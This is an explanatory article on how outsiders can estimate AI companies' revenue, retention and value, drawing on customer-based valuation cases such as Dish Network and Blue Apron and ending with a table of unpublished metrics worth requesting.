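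When a company sells AI as part of a bundle, its reported AI revenue also depends on how it divides the price. Suppose an office package costs $30 a month and an AI assistant would cost $20 by itself. The company adds the assistant to the package and raises the price to $36. It could count the $6 increase as AI revenue, or it could divide the $36 in proportion to the separate prices and count $14.40. In a press release about "AI-powered products", it could count all $36.

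Much of AI's value to Google and Meta may never appear as AI revenue. In late 2025, Gemini's mobile app earned about 60 cents a year per daily user, compared with about $9 for ChatGPT and almost $28 for Claude, according to *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026). With just over 60 million daily users, Gemini's app brought in roughly $40 million a year. Google earns over $260 billion a year from advertising, so if Gemini kept 1% of that from moving to rivals, it would protect more than $2.6 billion a year. Google would report that money as advertising revenue, so its accounts wouldn't show Gemini's contribution.

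| Company | What it publishes | What outsiders can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure revenue, revenue from OpenAI, occasional counts of Copilot seats | Other customers' AI spending, and Copilot's share of office bundles |
| Alphabet | Cloud revenue, Gemini users, token volumes | Gemini's effect on search advertising |
| Amazon | Cloud revenue, changes in the value of its Anthropic stake | AI computing from other computing, and Anthropic's payments from other customers' |
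| Meta | Advertising revenue | The revenue that AI adds by choosing better adverts |

Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind, which cites Amazon's filing. This investment gain is easier to find than the sales.

A growth rate isn't much use without the starting number. Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in a quarter. That could mean an increase from 1,000 to over 1,750 or from 100,000 to over 175,000.

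### Valuing a company through its customers

When a company doesn't publish retention, outsiders can sometimes estimate it. McCarthy and colleagues split revenue into how many customers arrive, how long they stay and how much they spend. Let *A*(*m*) be the number who join in month *m*, *S*(*k*) the share who remain after *k* months, and *p*(*t*) the average payment in month *t*. Revenue in month *t* is then approximately

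*p*(*t*) × [*A*(1)*S*(*t* − 1) + *A*(2)*S*(*t* − 2) + … + *A*(*t*)*S*(0)].

The researchers choose the arrival and retention curves that best reproduce the company's published counts of customers gained, lost and remaining. They project revenue decades ahead, subtract costs and taxes, and discount later cash because it is worth less today. They then add the company's other assets and subtract its debt to get the value of its shares.

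The method allows some customers to be more loyal than others. Suppose 50 customers each have a 2% chance of leaving every month and another 50 have a 20% chance. The average in the first month is 11%, and if that rate held all year, about 25 customers would remain. About 43 would actually remain, because most of those with the 20% chance leave early. Assuming a constant churn rate therefore undervalues existing customers.

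McCarthy and colleagues tested the method on Dish Network, an American satellite television company, using data from 1996 to early 2015. They valued its shares at $64.62, within 3% of the market price of $66.38. For the satellite radio company Sirius XM, they estimated $4.24 a share when the market price was $3.90. The method also predicted Dish's customer numbers two years ahead more accurately than earlier models did. This is better evidence of accuracy than matching the share price, since the market can be wrong.

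The researchers also concluded that more or better retention data would help Dish's investors most. Uncertainty about retention changed the estimated share price by about 3.4% in either direction, compared with only 0.2% for uncertainty about how many customers Dish would gain.

### Blue Apron's missing churn

Blue Apron, an American meal-kit company, went public in June 2017 without publishing its churn. According to Fortune (2017), its prospectus did include 1.04 million customers, 4.1 orders per customer in the latest quarter, $57.23 per order and a cost of $94 to acquire each customer. Multiplying the first three figures gives quarterly revenue of about $244 million.

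McCarthy used Blue Apron's marketing figures to estimate how many customers it had lost. He divided marketing costs by the cost per new customer to get the number who had joined, then subtracted those who remained. He estimated that the company had gained about 2.9 million customers and lost 1.9 million, according to The Spoon's *Blue Apron's Biggest Problem Pre-IPO*.

McCarthy's model implied that 72% of Blue Apron's customers would leave within six months, as Business Insider's *Blue Apron has a much bigger problem than Amazon* reports. In early 2017, the company spent about $147 to attract each new customer and needed 4.5 months to earn that back, so it lost money on roughly 70% of them. Even with very optimistic assumptions, McCarthy couldn't value the company above $1.6 billion, or $8.40 a share. It listed at $10 a share, or $1.9 billion.

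By 30 November the shares had fallen to $2.99, according to WDI Publishing, though the fall may have had other causes, such as Amazon's purchase of the grocer Whole Foods. Spending data from a sample of US consumers is a more direct check on McCarthy's estimate. About a third of Blue Apron's customers in the sample remained after six months, compared with over three quarters of Netflix's (Business Insider).

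### Why AI customers are harder to model

An outsider could estimate ChatGPT's churn in a similar way if OpenAI published how many new subscribers joined each quarter. If 25 million people joined in a quarter and the total rose from 90 million to 100 million, 15 million must have left.

Retention is harder to measure among metered customers, because they can stop using a model without cancelling anything. Fader and McCarthy have also applied customer-based valuation to companies without subscriptions, including the online furniture retailers Wayfair and Overstock, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Customer-Based Corporate Valuation for Publicly Traded Noncontractual Firms* explains that outsiders can't observe churn at such companies and that the timing and size of purchases are irregular.

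AI spending also changes much faster than a television bill. The table shows the expected revenue over three years from a customer who starts at $100 a month, under invented rates of loss and growth:

| Chance of leaving each month | Monthly growth in spending while the customer stays | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | $2,220 |
| 1.5% | 0% | $2,800 |
| 3% | 5% | $5,050 |
| 3% | 10% | $13,920 |

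Halving the risk of loss raises expected revenue by about 25%, while 5% monthly growth in spending more than doubles it. Anthropic's net retention of 900% equals growth of about 20% a month, which can't last for three years. A valuation would depend mostly on when the analyst expected that growth to stop. Anthropic's published quarterly series covers only two years, whereas Dish had published 19 years of data.

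### The figures worth asking for

A few unpublished figures would do more to separate lasting demand from temporary demand than another run-rate would:

| Missing figure | If demand is lasting | If demand is temporary | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue retention by cohort | Losses shrink as each cohort ages, and newer cohorts keep as much as older ones did | Newer cohorts lose more than older ones did at the same age | Price cuts lower retention even if use rises |
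| Revenue from customers older than a year | The amount keeps growing or holds steady | The amount falls while new sales raise the total | A few large customers can outweigh many losses |
| Share of revenue from venture-funded or investor customers | Small, or these customers can pay from their own sales | Large, and it rises and falls with funding rounds | Some would buy without the funding, and resellers can hide who the buyers are |
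| Renewals at full price | Most customers renew without a bigger discount and use what they buy | Customers leave or demand bigger discounts | The list price may itself have fallen |
| Margin by product | Each main product earns more than it costs to serve | Profitable products cover losses on others | Firms can divide shared computing costs in different ways |
| Revenue between model releases | Customers' spending holds up for months after a release | Spending jumps at each release, then fades | Holidays, rivals' releases and customers waiting for the next model |

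The most useful missing figures would probably be gross retention by cohort, which would show whether existing customers keep paying, and margin by product, which would show whether they pay more than the service costs to provide.

Readers need price information to interpret gross retention. If the price per token falls 40% and a customer uses 25% more tokens, the customer's spending falls by a quarter, so gross retention for that customer is 75% even though usage rose.

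The amount of revenue from older customers is more useful than its share of the total. If older customers pay $50 million and new customers pay $150 million, the older customers' share is 25%. If new customers pay only $50 million, that share rises to 50%, even though the older customers are no more loyal.

Funded customers matter for retention as well as revenue. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook planned to lower its rating of Anthropic's revenue if net retention without Google and Amazon fell below 120%. The published figure of 900% doesn't separate out those two companies, so we can't tell from it whether retention without them is above 120%, though a small group of funded customers could hardly account for all of the 900%.

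Revenue between model releases may be the hardest to interpret, because the releases are so close together. The leading model keeps its position for only 41 days on average, according to *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026). A typical quarter therefore includes about two changes of leader, and quarterly accounts can't separate revenue at the time of a release from revenue in the weeks that follow.

Cohen and colleagues used mobile app data to examine 15 launches by six AI companies. Across the market, daily users rose an average of 13.7% around each launch, and revenue rose 12%. ChatGPT's daily users slightly more than tripled over the 31-month study, an average of under 4% a month, so launches seem to have coincided with unusually fast growth. But some launches overlapped, press coverage may have attracted people, and the comparison ended 30 days after each launch. A developer could learn more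 by tracking the same customers' spending across releases and separating out those who bought only in the first few weeks after a release.
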